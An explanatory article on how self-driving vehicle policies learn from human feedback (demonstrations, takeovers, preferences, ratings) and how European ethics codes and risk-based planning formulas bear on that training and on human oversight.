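# Ethical principles and human oversight for self-driving vehicles trained with human feedback

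## How vehicles learn from people, and which people are involved

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer steers, brakes and accelerates for at least part of a trip. Older designs used separate programs to detect objects, predict their movement and plan a path around them, with many rules that engineers wrote by hand. Newer designs increasingly rely on a single neural network, called the policy, that turns sensor data directly into a planned path or a control command. The policy first learns to copy recorded human driving. Developers then correct it, often with signals from drivers who take the wheel, raters who score manoeuvres, or passengers and owners who state their preferences. All of these signals, including the recorded driving, count as human feedback.

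Training with human feedback closely links the ethics of driving to the oversight of vehicles. The ethics of driving includes questions such as how much risk a car may impose on a cyclist to save its passenger a few seconds. Oversight concerns who monitors the car and who is responsible when it does harm. When the people who monitor a car also supply its training data, the driving they tolerate can shape how the car drives later.

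### Driver assistance and automated driving

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the vehicle engineering body SAE International, provides the common vocabulary. Better known as J3016, it defines six levels, from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. The distinction that matters for oversight is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed at the same time, but a human must watch the road and remains the driver. The industry usually calls this driver assistance, although J3016 uses that term for Level 1. From Level 3 up, the hardware and software together are called an automated driving system, which performs the whole driving task within set conditions while it is engaged.

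According to SAE International's summary chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), the person in the driver's seat is driving when a Level 2 feature is on, even with both feet off the pedals, but is not driving when a Level 3 feature is on. *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2024) adds that a Level 3 driver may do something else until the vehicle signals that it needs help, while a Level 4 vehicle can carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre by itself if nobody responds. Robotaxis that work within a limited area are Level 4, and their passengers have no part in the driving.

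The automation level applies to the feature in use, so a car can change level during a trip. The level also describes the role the designers gave the human, regardless of what the human does. In SAE International's example, a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver.

### Imitation first, then post-training

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe the usual training order as two stages. The first is imitation learning. Developers take a large set of recorded drives and cut it into pairs, each with an observation $o_i$ (camera images, the vehicle's speed, a navigation command) and the path $y_i$ that the recorded driver took next. Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ until its outputs lie as close as possible, on average, to the recorded paths:

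$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is the policy's output and $L$ measures how far that output is from the recorded path. The formula does not distinguish considerate drivers from impatient ones, so if the recorded drivers roll through stop signs, a policy that does the same scores well.

The method works up to a point. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes a 2016 system that learned this way and could then drive in traffic on local roads. The method's characteristic weakness is that small errors compound. Suppose the policy steers a few inches too far to the right. Human drivers mostly keep to their place in the lane, so the recordings hold few examples of how to recover. The next camera image is a little unfamiliar, which makes the next output a little worse, and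 the car drifts further from the situations in its training data until it leaves the lane.

In 2010, Ross and Bagnell derived a classic worst-case estimate of this problem, which *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates. If the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step and a drive has $H$ steps, the total shortfall against the expert can grow to the order of $\min\{H, \epsilon H^2\}$. For example, a policy that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 in a minute. If it gets one in 10,000 wrong and mistakes have no after-effects, the expected shortfall is 0.06 of a decision. The bound allows 36, because one early mistake can spoil everything after it. The theoretical results are worse for continuous control, which is closer to steering. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites work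 by Simchowitz and colleagues in which the errors grow exponentially and no change to the learning procedure alone prevents it.

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of the driving policy for openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system. One version learned only by imitating recorded drives. The other two practised in simulators and learned from the results of their own steering. In 24 simulated tests, the car started slightly out of position and had to settle back into its lane. The imitation-only policy passed 5 of them, and both of the others passed all 24. Yet the imitation-only policy came closest to the human path on recordings not used in training, with an average error of 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394 for the others.

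The two results are consistent because they come from different kinds of test. The 24 lane tests were closed-loop, meaning the vehicle's actions changed what happened next, as they do on a road. A test on fixed recordings is open-loop. Every new image comes from the human's drive, which in effect puts the car back in the middle of the lane before the next decision, so drift never builds up. Both simulator-trained versions later steered on real roads for a group of 500 users, while conventional cruise control set the speed.

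Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, found a similar pattern across more models. They ran planners through 433 simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. Every model without closed-loop training left the road or its route 2.5 to 3.8 times as often as it hit something in front. They acknowledge that some of the failures probably occurred because the images looked unlike the training data. In one trial, training a model longer to imitate human recordings gave the best match to recorded paths but also the largest rise in at-fault failures, although the change in overall score was within the noise.

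Further training using only recordings of human driving reduced the openpilot model's failed scenes from 247 to 91. Closed-loop practice then reduced them to about 35, with steering corrections supplied by a program with access to the map rather than by a person.

*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) offers a partial counter-example. Its policy learned from about 3.3 hours of demonstrations that included no recoveries, then drove for hours on simulated roads without a collision. But there was no other traffic on those roads, and the demonstrations came from an autopilot program whose manoeuvres the developers could control and verify, which made them much cleaner than ordinary recordings of human drivers in traffic.

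Imitation has another problem besides drift. Yang and colleagues point out that two paths can be equally far from the recorded one even though one is smooth and the other is full of hard braking. Distance from a recording is therefore a poor measure of good driving, which is a major reason for the next stage.

Post-training refines a driving model after it has learned to imitate. Yang and colleagues sort the methods by the kind of signal that developers use. Developers can have the model copy better paths from a stronger teacher, or train it on comparisons that mark one behaviour as better than another. They can also score each behaviour with a reward and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Yang and colleagues also include methods that leave the model unchanged and pick the best of several proposed paths while the car drives.

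Many teacher-based methods descend from dataset aggregation, or DAgger, which targets compounding errors. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives the steps: let the policy drive, ask an expert for the correct action in each situation the policy reached, add those answers to the training data, train again, and repeat. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that this brings no improvement in the worst case, but the driving results above suggest that real roads are easier than the worst case. On a real road, the obvious expert is the person in the driver's seat, who can show the correct action by taking the wheel.

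### Four kinds of human feedback

A demonstration is a recording of someone driving. It shows one thing a driver did in a situation, with realistic timing and in real traffic, but not the options the driver rejected or the reasons for the choice. This matters most in unusual situations, where several different paths may be reasonable. In *WOD-E2E*, a dataset of rare and difficult scenes from the robotaxi company Waymo, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) object for this reason to scoring a policy by its distance from a single recorded path. Their recordings also include both manual and automated driving, so a recorded path may not be a human's.

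In a takeover, often called a disengagement in testing records, a human in the vehicle takes control from the system. The record shows where a particular person would not let the vehicle continue and what that person did in the next few seconds. It cannot show whether anything bad would have happened otherwise, because the takeover prevents anyone from finding out. Takeovers can also have mundane motives, so treating each one as a judgement about safety would misread many of them. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used takeovers from vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The largest group, 35.8 per cent, concerned navigation, including failures to follow the route into a right turn, while 22.3 per cent concerned obstacle avoidance.

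A preference comparison asks a person which of two driving behaviours is better. People find this easier than giving a number, and it suits the common case in which both paths are possible and the only issue is which is more appropriate. The answer does not show how much better the chosen path is, or whether it is any good, so a person may prefer the milder of two swerves even when both are reckless. Much also depends on who chooses the pair. Yang and colleagues warn that the policy may gain little if the two paths do not differ in anything that matters.

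A rating scores a single behaviour. In the procedure of Xu and colleagues, a trained rater finds the moment at which a scene demands a decision. A separate model has already proposed up to 64 paths, which software reduces to usually fewer than 12. The rater selects three, at least one of them appropriate, and starts each at 10 points. The rater deducts 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient progress. Under this basic scheme, an illegal move loses as many points as an unsafe one, and a path with both unnecessary braking and inefficient progress loses as many as a path with a single safety fault, though raters may deduct more when faults coincide. A rating therefore reflects both the rater's judgement of the scene and the priorities of whoever wrote the scoring scheme.

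Ratings add information that recordings lack. Across 19 entries to Waymo's public competition, the rating-based score and the distance from the recorded path were only mildly correlated. But raters work at a screen and, unlike drivers, can scroll forward to see what other road users did next. Those road users also move as recorded, whichever path the rater is considering. Researchers have still begun to train models on the scores as well as test with them. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) uses 120 of Waymo's 478 scored validation frames as training data and keeps the other 358 for comparisons.

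Much of the preference training in driving research involves no human judge. Yang and colleagues describe DriveDPO, which bases its preferences on closeness to human driving and on safety scores computed by fixed rules, and VL-DPO, in which a vision-language model (a network that handles images and text together) generates the preference pairs. Reward models, which learn to score any driving behaviour, can also be trained without human judges. IRL-VLA trains one on the output of a benchmark formula, whereas DriveCritic trains its evaluator on comparisons that people made. Even takeover data may be synthetic. *TakeAD* (2025) automatically generates preference pairs during training from takeovers and the model's latest predictions. Ren and colleagues note that the driver who takes over is a privileged expert, meaning a program that runs in a simulator and has information a real car would not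 have. A developer chose the rules and weights behind the computed scores, settling the trade-off once for every scene, and nobody looked at the individual manoeuvres.

### The people involved

Recorded drivers supply the demonstrations, often on ordinary trips and without meaning to teach anyone. Raters score and compare driving afterwards. Customers who use driver assistance supervise it on public roads, because at Level 2 they are the drivers. Safety operators do similar work as employees in test vehicles, where they must intervene when the system errs. Ren and colleagues studied vehicles supervised by "drivers or safety testers". Takeovers by both groups went into one training set, although a paid tester and a commuter late for work may well have different thresholds for taking over.

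Other people oversee the vehicle from a distance. A remote assistant provides information the vehicle requests or suggests a path, without steering or braking it. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates it. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) reports that J3016 now defines these as separate functions, and that driving a car from elsewhere does not count as automated driving. A driverless taxi has nobody aboard whose job is to take over, so it does not produce the onboard takeovers used to train Level 2 systems. Help from remote staff may be the nearest substitute.

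Developers have more influence over how the vehicle drives than any of these people, though they see fewer individual manoeuvres. They select the recordings, write the raters' instructions and decide which takeovers to keep. Gros and colleagues use "human before the loop" for control people exercise in design, development and governance, before the vehicle meets any particular situation. Fleet operators, the companies that run the vehicles, decide where and when to run them and who watches them.

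One person can hold two of these roles at once. When a driver in the study by Ren and colleagues took over to prevent harm or a wrong turn, the vehicle saved the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after for later training. The driver was acting as an overseer but also became a teacher.

Supervising a car and teaching it call for different conduct. A good overseer takes over on suspicion, because a needless takeover does little harm and a missed one may kill someone. If a driver brakes for a cyclist the car was about to give plenty of room, that is sound supervision, but a policy that copies the braking learns to avoid a safe manoeuvre. A policy that imitates late takeovers will also respond late. Developers use takeover algorithms to try to repair such data.

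Mistakes are harder to correct when the driver should have taken over but didn't. Ren and colleagues use stretches of automated driving without an intervention as examples of what the policy should do. That is reasonable if the driver was watching. But if the driver was looking at a phone while the car passed too close to a parked van, the log records the mistake as acceptable driving.

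## Choosing the ethical principles

A driver who takes the wheel or a rater who deducts points applies some standard of good driving. Somebody has to choose that standard before a vehicle can learn anything useful from these judgements. Three European expert groups have published detailed codes for automated vehicles that could provide one.

The three codes described here set out ethical principles for self-driving vehicles but are not law. The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) wrote the earliest, a set of 20 rules for the transport ministry, mainly for vehicles at Levels 4 and 5. Udo di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the commission, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, car company executives, an auxiliary bishop and the head of the national consumer federation. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues,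 2020) makes 20 recommendations to the European Commission, based on the rights in the EU treaties. *AI4People* (Lütge, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) contains the AI4People-Automotive committee's separate recommendations for companies and governments. Lütge had also sat on the German commission.

None of the three main codes mentions raters, preference comparisons or reward models in its rules or recommendations, so applying them to feedback training takes inference. A few passages come close. For example, the Ethics Commission proposed a database of situations in which a vehicle misread its surroundings and the automated mode switched off. This resembles a log of takeovers, but its main purpose was to support common standards and acceptance tests. The latest entry in Connected Automated Driving's *Ethical Guidelines*, a list of guidance for European projects, is a 2024 framework for sharing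 data. The list omits national texts such as the United Kingdom's draft safety principles, so a newer code that explicitly covers human feedback may exist elsewhere.

### Crashes that cannot be avoided

German Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. The Ethics Commission adopted it despite awkward cases, such as a car that might cause an oil spill by hitting a road tanker to spare a pedestrian. The Commission chose this plausible rule because vehicles could not follow a better one.

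Choices between one human life and another are harder. According to Rule 8, nobody can program these decisions in a way that is beyond ethical question, because they depend too much on the particular situation. In Germany, a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court may still find the driver not culpable. The commission saw no way to program a car in advance with the kind of judgement a court makes after the event.

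Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", which looks like a contradiction.

The commission's answer depends on when the decision is made. Suppose a new braking strategy lowers everyone's yearly risk of death from 5 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000, although a few of the people who die under it would have survived under the old one. Nobody can know beforehand who those few will be, so everyone has a reason to accept the change. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination. But it regards it as wrong for a car already facing a collision to steer onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian who was in no danger, however many people in the road that saves.

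Its members did not fully agree about another case, in which several people are already in immediate danger and the car can affect only how many of them die. Minimising deaths seemed reasonable to them in that case, but they asked for more study.

In Recommendation 6, Bonnefon and colleagues focus on a vehicle's conduct before a dilemma instead of listing correct outcomes. They consider its behaviour in the dilemma acceptable by default if it followed their ethical principles throughout the approach, shared risk fairly among road users, and could not reasonably have prevented the dilemma by acting earlier. They point out that the results of a vehicle's options are often uncertain, and that it can be hard to identify exactly when ordinary risk management becomes a dilemma. If a car passes a row of parked vans at 50 km/h and cannot stop for a child, the main question under this approach is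 why it was travelling at 50 km/h.

Lütge and colleagues would permit a "responsible balancing of risk or estimated harm" at all times. The balancing may consider the type and speed of the road users and the angle of impact, but not personal features such as age or gender. This is easier to build into software than Rule 9, but it is hard to reconcile with that rule because a planner that minimises total estimated injury will sometimes steer towards one person to avoid two. Lütge and colleagues cite Rule 9's sentence on reducing injuries in support, but leave out the commission's condition that the programming must lower the risk to every road user equally.

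### Everyday risk

Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione (2021) argue in *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars* that crash dilemmas have misdirected the whole debate. They criticise the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. The problem assumes that every outcome is known, but a real car has only probabilities about what is in front of it and what a pedestrian will do next. It also assumes that the car can sort people by characteristics that the law forbids it to use. Companies make other ethical decisions that get far less attention, such as fitting a cheap sensor when a more expensive one would substantially improve the car's decisions.

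The two later codes largely agree. Bonnefon and colleagues write that dilemmas are neither the only nor the most urgent ethical issue in vehicle safety, and Lütge and colleagues argue for moving away from them. Dilemmas do deserve less emphasis, but the question of who bears the risk remains. A car that moves half a metre to the left gives a cyclist more room and an oncoming driver less. The car makes thousands of such choices without a crash, and together they affect who eventually gets hurt. Most human feedback is also about choices like these.

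The EU recommendations are stricter than the German rules about how everyday risk is spread among road users. Rule 2 allows approval only if the vehicles cause less harm than human drivers, and Rule 5 calls for defensive driving that poses as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. Recommendation 1 adds that no category of road user may be worse off than under conventional driving, and that every new model or update must meet this standard separately. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 people over some distance, 10 of them cyclists, and an updated vehicle would injure 80 over the same distance, 12 of them cyclists. The update would satisfy Rule 2 read alone but fail Recommendation 1. Lower emissions or less congestion could not make up for the additional injuries to cyclists.

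Recommendation 5 goes beyond preventing new inequality. It compares each group's share of harm with its share of time on the road. If cyclists account for 4 per cent of road time and 12 per cent of deaths, their ratio is three, and regulators may require vehicles to help lower it by slowing near cyclists or giving them more space. Bonnefon and colleagues add the conditions that the vehicle must be able to recognise the group reliably and that total harm to other groups must not rise above its present level.

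They also suggest extra caution around young children and wheelchair users. This is compatible with the German ban on distinctions by age and physical constitution, because that ban applies to unavoidable accidents. A car may slow down because a child is unpredictable without ranking the child's life above an adult's. Developers who train cars with human feedback need to separate caution from ranking lives, because a rater's preference for a wider gap around children could teach the car either one.

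A system that imitates human drivers can also learn unfairness that no one intended to teach. Lütge and colleagues cite an American study of crosswalks in which twice as many cars passed Black pedestrians as white pedestrians before one stopped, and Black pedestrians waited 32 per cent longer. They warn that a system trained on such driving may learn the pattern. Each recording could show an unremarkable driver who hit nobody, so a reviewer who checked one clip at a time would probably miss the problem.

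Traffic law poses a similar difficulty. Under EU Recommendation 4, safety may sometimes justify breaking a traffic rule, for instance by mounting a kerb to let an ambulance through, but comfort and efficiency never can. Human drivers break rules for all of these reasons, and a recording shows that a driver broke a rule but not why.

### Explanation, oversight and accountability

German Rule 12 treats explanation mainly as a duty to the public. Developers' guidance for programming vehicles should be as transparent as possible, and an independent body should review it. The EU recommendations extend the duty to single events. A person affected by a decision should be able to get an understandable explanation of it, such as what would have had to be different for the car not to swerve. Recommendation 18 adds that each action should be explainable through the choices of at least one human involved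 in designing, controlling or using the vehicle.

Bonnefon and colleagues describe a car whose behaviour depends on its driver, the manufacturer, two software companies and the recorded experience of many other drivers, and warn that it may be unclear who can explain what the car did. Training a car on thousands of human ratings also makes this harder to establish, because no single rater decided how it would behave at a given junction. The people best placed to explain its behaviour are probably those who chose the raters, wrote their instructions and approved the release.

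Lütge and colleagues treat transparency mainly as a means to other ends. Their most useful demand for feedback training is that companies keep their training datasets, document how they selected them and describe the training method.

All three codes give humans some power to intervene, but they differ on how much. The Ethics Commission rejected the idea that safety always outranks freedom, and it was wary of denying drivers the right to take control. Its Rule 16 requires that it always be clear who is in control and that records of handovers be stored. Lütge and colleagues tie the override to the level of automation. It should work at any time up to Level 3, only when it does not undermine the vehicle's safety mechanisms at Level 4, and is unnecessary at Level 5. One of their suggestions for Level 4 is a time lag, which would also affect the training data because the record would show the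 human acting later than they decided to.

The German and EU codes oppose abrupt handovers. Bonnefon and colleagues cite a simulator study in which drivers had two seconds to respond to a failure just before a curve, and none kept the car on the road.

Rule 10 shifts accountability from the motorist towards manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that make the relevant decisions. Rule 11 obliges companies to keep monitoring and improving their vehicles after delivery. The EU group separates the duty to explain from blame and legal liability, so a company can owe an explanation even when it owes no damages. It also warns against scapegoating, such as blaming a user for a crash after a split-second handover, or an individual developer for a choice the employer made. Lütge and colleagues put more weight on procedure and recommend regular internal audits backed by independent ones.

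### The German rule on self-learning

Rule 18 applies most directly to vehicles that keep learning after sale. It allows systems that are "self-learning in vehicle operation" to the extent that they make driving safer. They must also meet the safety requirements for functions relevant to vehicle control and not undermine the other rules. The rule also recommends giving relevant scenarios to a neutral body, which would use them to develop common standards.

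The Ethics Commission's discussion of the rule is stricter than the rule itself. The commission distinguishes learning systems, which developers train before release, from self-learning systems, which also improve themselves while in use. Cars with self-learning systems gradually diverge in what they have learned. The commission wanted regulators to keep these systems out of safety-critical functions until there was enough certainty that they judge situations correctly. In 2017 it could imagine using them only in functions that do not directly affect safety, such as an interface that adapts to the driver's habits.

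A car that adjusted its steering policy each time its owner took over would clearly fall under this restriction. Most post-training works differently. If a developer collects takeover clips like those Ren and colleagues used, retrains one model, tests it and sends the same version to every car, their policies stay identical and no car learns while driving. Under the commission's definitions, this looks like a learning system that the developer replaces from time to time.

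That reading is an inference, and it becomes less convincing as updates become more frequent. A fleet that receives a new policy every night, based on the previous day's takeovers, is in practice improving from its own operation, even if it is not technically doing so. The commission's other concern, whether anyone has good reason to trust the changed system, also applies to central retraining. EU Recommendation 1 covers this more directly because it applies to each update, wherever the learning took place.

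Personal settings are harder to judge. The commission gave adapting vehicle dynamics to the driver as an example of self-learning already in use, and it accepted an interface that learns a driver's style. A car could also learn how closely its owner likes to follow other traffic, but following distance affects the safety of the driver ahead, who has not agreed to it.

### Public preferences as a guide

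The codes leave many trade-offs open, including how much room to give a cyclist and how much to slow down near a school. One way to settle them is to ask the public. Before chairing the EU group, Jean-François Bonnefon co-wrote the two best-known studies of what people want self-driving cars to do in a crash.

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), ran six online surveys with 1,928 participants in the United States. In one of them, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval averaged 23 per cent when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian. Participants nevertheless said they would rather buy a car that protected its passengers. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the government required to minimise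 deaths. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan warned that such regulation could increase deaths overall if it delayed the adoption of safer vehicles. However, participants were answering questions about imaginary cars, and their stated intentions are weak evidence of what they would actually buy.

Awad and colleagues asked similar questions on a much larger scale in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). Their website, the Moral Machine, showed each visitor 13 scenarios in which a car could not avoid killing someone, and the visitor chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. The site collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over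 fewer, and the young over the old. Averaged over the other factors, a young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old character's. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries.

One argument for using public preferences is that a robotaxi company's choices put pedestrians and cyclists at risk even though they have bought nothing from it, so it seems wrong for the company to make those choices alone. According to Connected Automated Driving's *How to deliver safe, ethical, equitable road use with automated vehicles* (2023), the systems that control vehicles cannot work out the ethical principles behind their own behaviour, so people must supply them. The proposal is a framework of "ethical goal functions", overseen by regulators, that sets out how society expects the vehicles to behave. Affected communities would help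 to decide its content. Reed (2021) argues that government bodies should define these functions urgently, and that the functions could differ between regions and change over time.

There is also a practical argument for considering public opinion, since a rule that most people find repugnant may not last. Awad and colleagues noted that people must tolerate the vehicles on their roads, though they did not claim that the public should have the final word.

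The main objection to relying on popular preferences is that they can be discriminatory. German Rule 9 prohibits the preference for sparing the young that the Moral Machine found, and collecting 40 million answers does not make that preference less discriminatory. The website's visitors were also self-selected and disproportionately young, male and educated. Holstein and colleagues add that the experiment recorded what people believe they would do, which they consider no basis for designing a car. But they also cite Noothigattu and colleagues, who have already used the Moral Machine's data to build a decision-making algorithm.

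Preferences can also be inconsistent. The 2016 participants approved of one kind of car but wanted to ride in another. If developers learn from owners, the feedback will tend to favour the person inside the car, even if the same owners would vote for something more even-handed. Gros (2025) asked people which considerations should count in a vehicle's decisions, and found that the importance of physical harm, psychological harm, legality and self-preservation varied significantly between critical and non-critical scenarios. Ratings gathered from near-crashes may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary driving.

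Reed Mobility's *Self-driving but guided by humans* (2023), a British project, asked people directly about ordinary driving, using a survey and workshops on self-driving buses. Highways News' *Citizens help shape the future of self-driving vehicles* reports that 17 per cent strongly agreed that the buses should keep up with traffic, within the speed limit, even if this increased the risk to pedestrians, while 16 per cent strongly disagreed, a split that an average would hide.

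The workshops looked for conditions that the buses must meet to be acceptable at all. ITS UK's *Self-driving but guided by people* reports that these included not making safety worse, not taking risks to save time or money, and protecting all road users equally. The workshops produced a much firmer answer than the survey, but they asked a different question of far fewer people, so discussion may not explain the difference.

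Public preferences are useful evidence about trade-offs that the law leaves open, such as whether a bus should pass cyclists more slowly and arrive a minute later, but they are a poor basis for deciding whose life counts for more. Bonnefon and colleagues similarly recommend broad public deliberation within the limits of fundamental rights. The same limits should apply to paid raters, who are in effect a small, unelected public. If most of them share a prejudice, a reward model trained on their comparisons will probably learn it, even if no question mentions age or race.

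### Duties that follow for feedback training

The codes conflict most over consent. German Rule 15 lets vehicle keepers and users decide whether anyone may use their data, while Rule 11 obliges manufacturers to observe and improve the cars they have sold. A developer could argue that training on takeovers is part of that duty. But the EU code requires explicit consent for any purpose that isn't necessary for the car to function, and improving next year's model is arguably such a purpose, so it is safer to ask separately for permission to train.

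The table separates duties that a code states from those that are only inferred for feedback training.

| Area | Duty | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Rater selection | Include a broad range of people in development teams | Stated by Lütge and colleagues and, for design teams, in EU Recommendation 11 |
| Rater selection | Recruit raters who walk, cycle or use wheelchairs as well as drivers, and report where groups disagree | Inferred from the same passages |
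| Consent | Let vehicle keepers and users decide whether others may use their data | Stated in German Rule 15 |
| Consent | Keep the car fully usable if its owner refuses to share takeovers for training | Inferred; EU Recommendation 7 states this for data the car does not need in order to work safely |
| Privacy | Tell pedestrians and other road users about data collection that may affect their privacy | Stated in EU Recommendation 10 |
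| Privacy | Obscure faces and number plates before raters watch a clip | Inferred from the principle of collecting and using as little personal data as possible |
| Records | Keep training datasets and document how they were selected and used | Stated by Lütge and colleagues |
| Records | Keep raters' instructions and individual judgements, linked to the software release they influenced | Inferred from the duties to document training and explain behaviour |
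| Limits on learning | Make no distinction by personal features in an unavoidable crash | Stated in German Rule 9 |
| Limits on learning | Test vehicle systems for unfair differences in performance by skin tone, gender and age | Stated by Lütge and colleagues; applying it to reward models is inferred |
| Limits on learning | Remove examples that reward breaking traffic law for comfort or speed | Inferred from EU Recommendation 4 |
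| Limits on learning | Keep self-learning in operation away from safety-critical functions until there is enough certainty that it is safe | Stated in the Ethics Commission's discussion of self-learning |
| Limits on learning | Check that each retrained version leaves no group of road users worse off than conventional driving would | Stated for every update in EU Recommendation 1; applying it to feedback training is inferred |

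## Writing the principles into the planner as costs and rules

The European codes state duties in words, but a vehicle's planner, the software that chooses its path, works with numbers. The most direct way to connect the two is to write a principle as a cost that the planner keeps low or a rule that it follows. This method doesn't require raters or takeovers, but it leaves the ethical choices to whoever writes the formula.

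### Risk as probability times harm

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, define the risk to a road user as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do:

$$R = p \times H$$

Harm runs from 0, for a collision that injures nobody, to 1, for the worst possible injury. A 2 per cent chance of a collision with harm 0.3 gives a risk of 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006. The planner cannot aim for zero risk for everyone, because the car would then never move.

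To get the probability, a neural network predicts each road user's most likely path and a spread of other positions around that path. The planner uses these predictions to calculate the chance of a collision at each point of its own path.

The harm comes from physics and crash statistics. When road users A and B collide, the sudden change in A's speed depends on B's share of their combined mass and on $u$, the speed of one relative to the other:

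$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}\,u, \qquad u = \sqrt{(v_A - v_B\cos\alpha)^2 + (v_B\sin\alpha)^2}$$

Here $m$ is mass, $v$ is speed and $\alpha$ is the angle between their directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 30 km/h hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still. The pedestrian's speed changes by about 28.6 km/h and the car's by 1.4 km/h. A curve fitted to American crash reports converts the change in speed and the part of the vehicle that was hit into a probability of serious injury, which serves as the harm value. Pedestrians and cyclists have a separate curve from people inside vehicles. Geisslinger and colleagues leave out age, gender and damage to property, and they decline to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury.

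### Five principles in one planner

At each time step, their planner generates many candidate paths, estimates the risk each one poses to each road user, and picks one to follow until the next step. A path's risk to a road user is the highest value that $pH$ reaches at any moment, so a brief close pass can score the same as a prolonged one.

Under one of the five principles, maximum acceptable risk, the planner first discards any path whose risk exceeds a ceiling. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed this ceiling and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however much time overtaking would save. For each remaining path, the planner adds up costs for risk, comfort and progress, then chooses the path with the lowest total. If no acceptable path exists, it ignores comfort and progress and considers only risk.

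The other four principles make up the risk cost:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

Here $J_B$ is the average risk across road users. $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of them, so it rises when one person bears much more risk than another. $J_M$ depends on the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely. It is based on the philosopher John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst-off. $J_R$ is a discount on the risk of road users who helped create the danger. The weights $w$ set how much each term counts.

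To apply the discount, the planner works out the area that each road user could physically reach without breaking a traffic rule. Someone who would be hit outside that area has probably broken a rule, so their risk counts for less, but never for zero. Motor vehicles always carry a little responsibility because of their mass. Geisslinger and colleagues hope that the discount will discourage people from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. They also concede that the software cannot tell a pedestrian who runs into the road out of carelessness from one who is running for their life, which is a serious difficulty because the two deserve different treatment.

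Tests in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and others built to be dangerous, compared the ethical planner with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than the selfish one did, but the car's occupants to slightly more. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than the people in the car, because a collision hurts them more.

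The simulated crashes support the ethical planner less clearly. Total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility principle, and its effect remains unknown.

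### How the weights choose a path

An invented example shows what the weights do. A car can take either of two paths past a pedestrian, with one passenger aboard.

| | Risk to pedestrian | Risk to passenger | Total risk | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Path B | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

Minimising total risk picks path A. Protecting whoever is worst off picks path B, which lowers the pedestrian's risk by a third and quadruples the passenger's. If a planner adds the two considerations together, with weight $w_T$ on the total and $w_W$ on the highest individual risk, path A wins only when

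$$0.007\,w_T + 0.006\,w_W < 0.008\,w_T + 0.004\,w_W$$

which simplifies to $w_T > 2w_W$. Total risk has to count more than twice as much as the worst-off person's risk before the car takes path A.

Small technical choices change that threshold. Geisslinger and colleagues use average risk instead of total risk, which halves the first term when there are two people, so its weight would have to be more than four times the other. For some weights, the choice between a total and an average therefore decides which path the car takes, though few people would think of it as an ethical choice. A maximum acceptable risk of 0.005 would rule out path A whatever the weights.

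The example simplifies one part of their planner, the worst-off term, which actually depends only on the size of the possible harm and not on its probability. Suppose the pedestrian faces a 1 per cent chance of harm 0.6 on path A and a 0.5 per cent chance of harm 0.8 on path B, and the possible harms to the passenger are smaller. The worst-off term then favours path A, even though the pedestrian bears more risk there.

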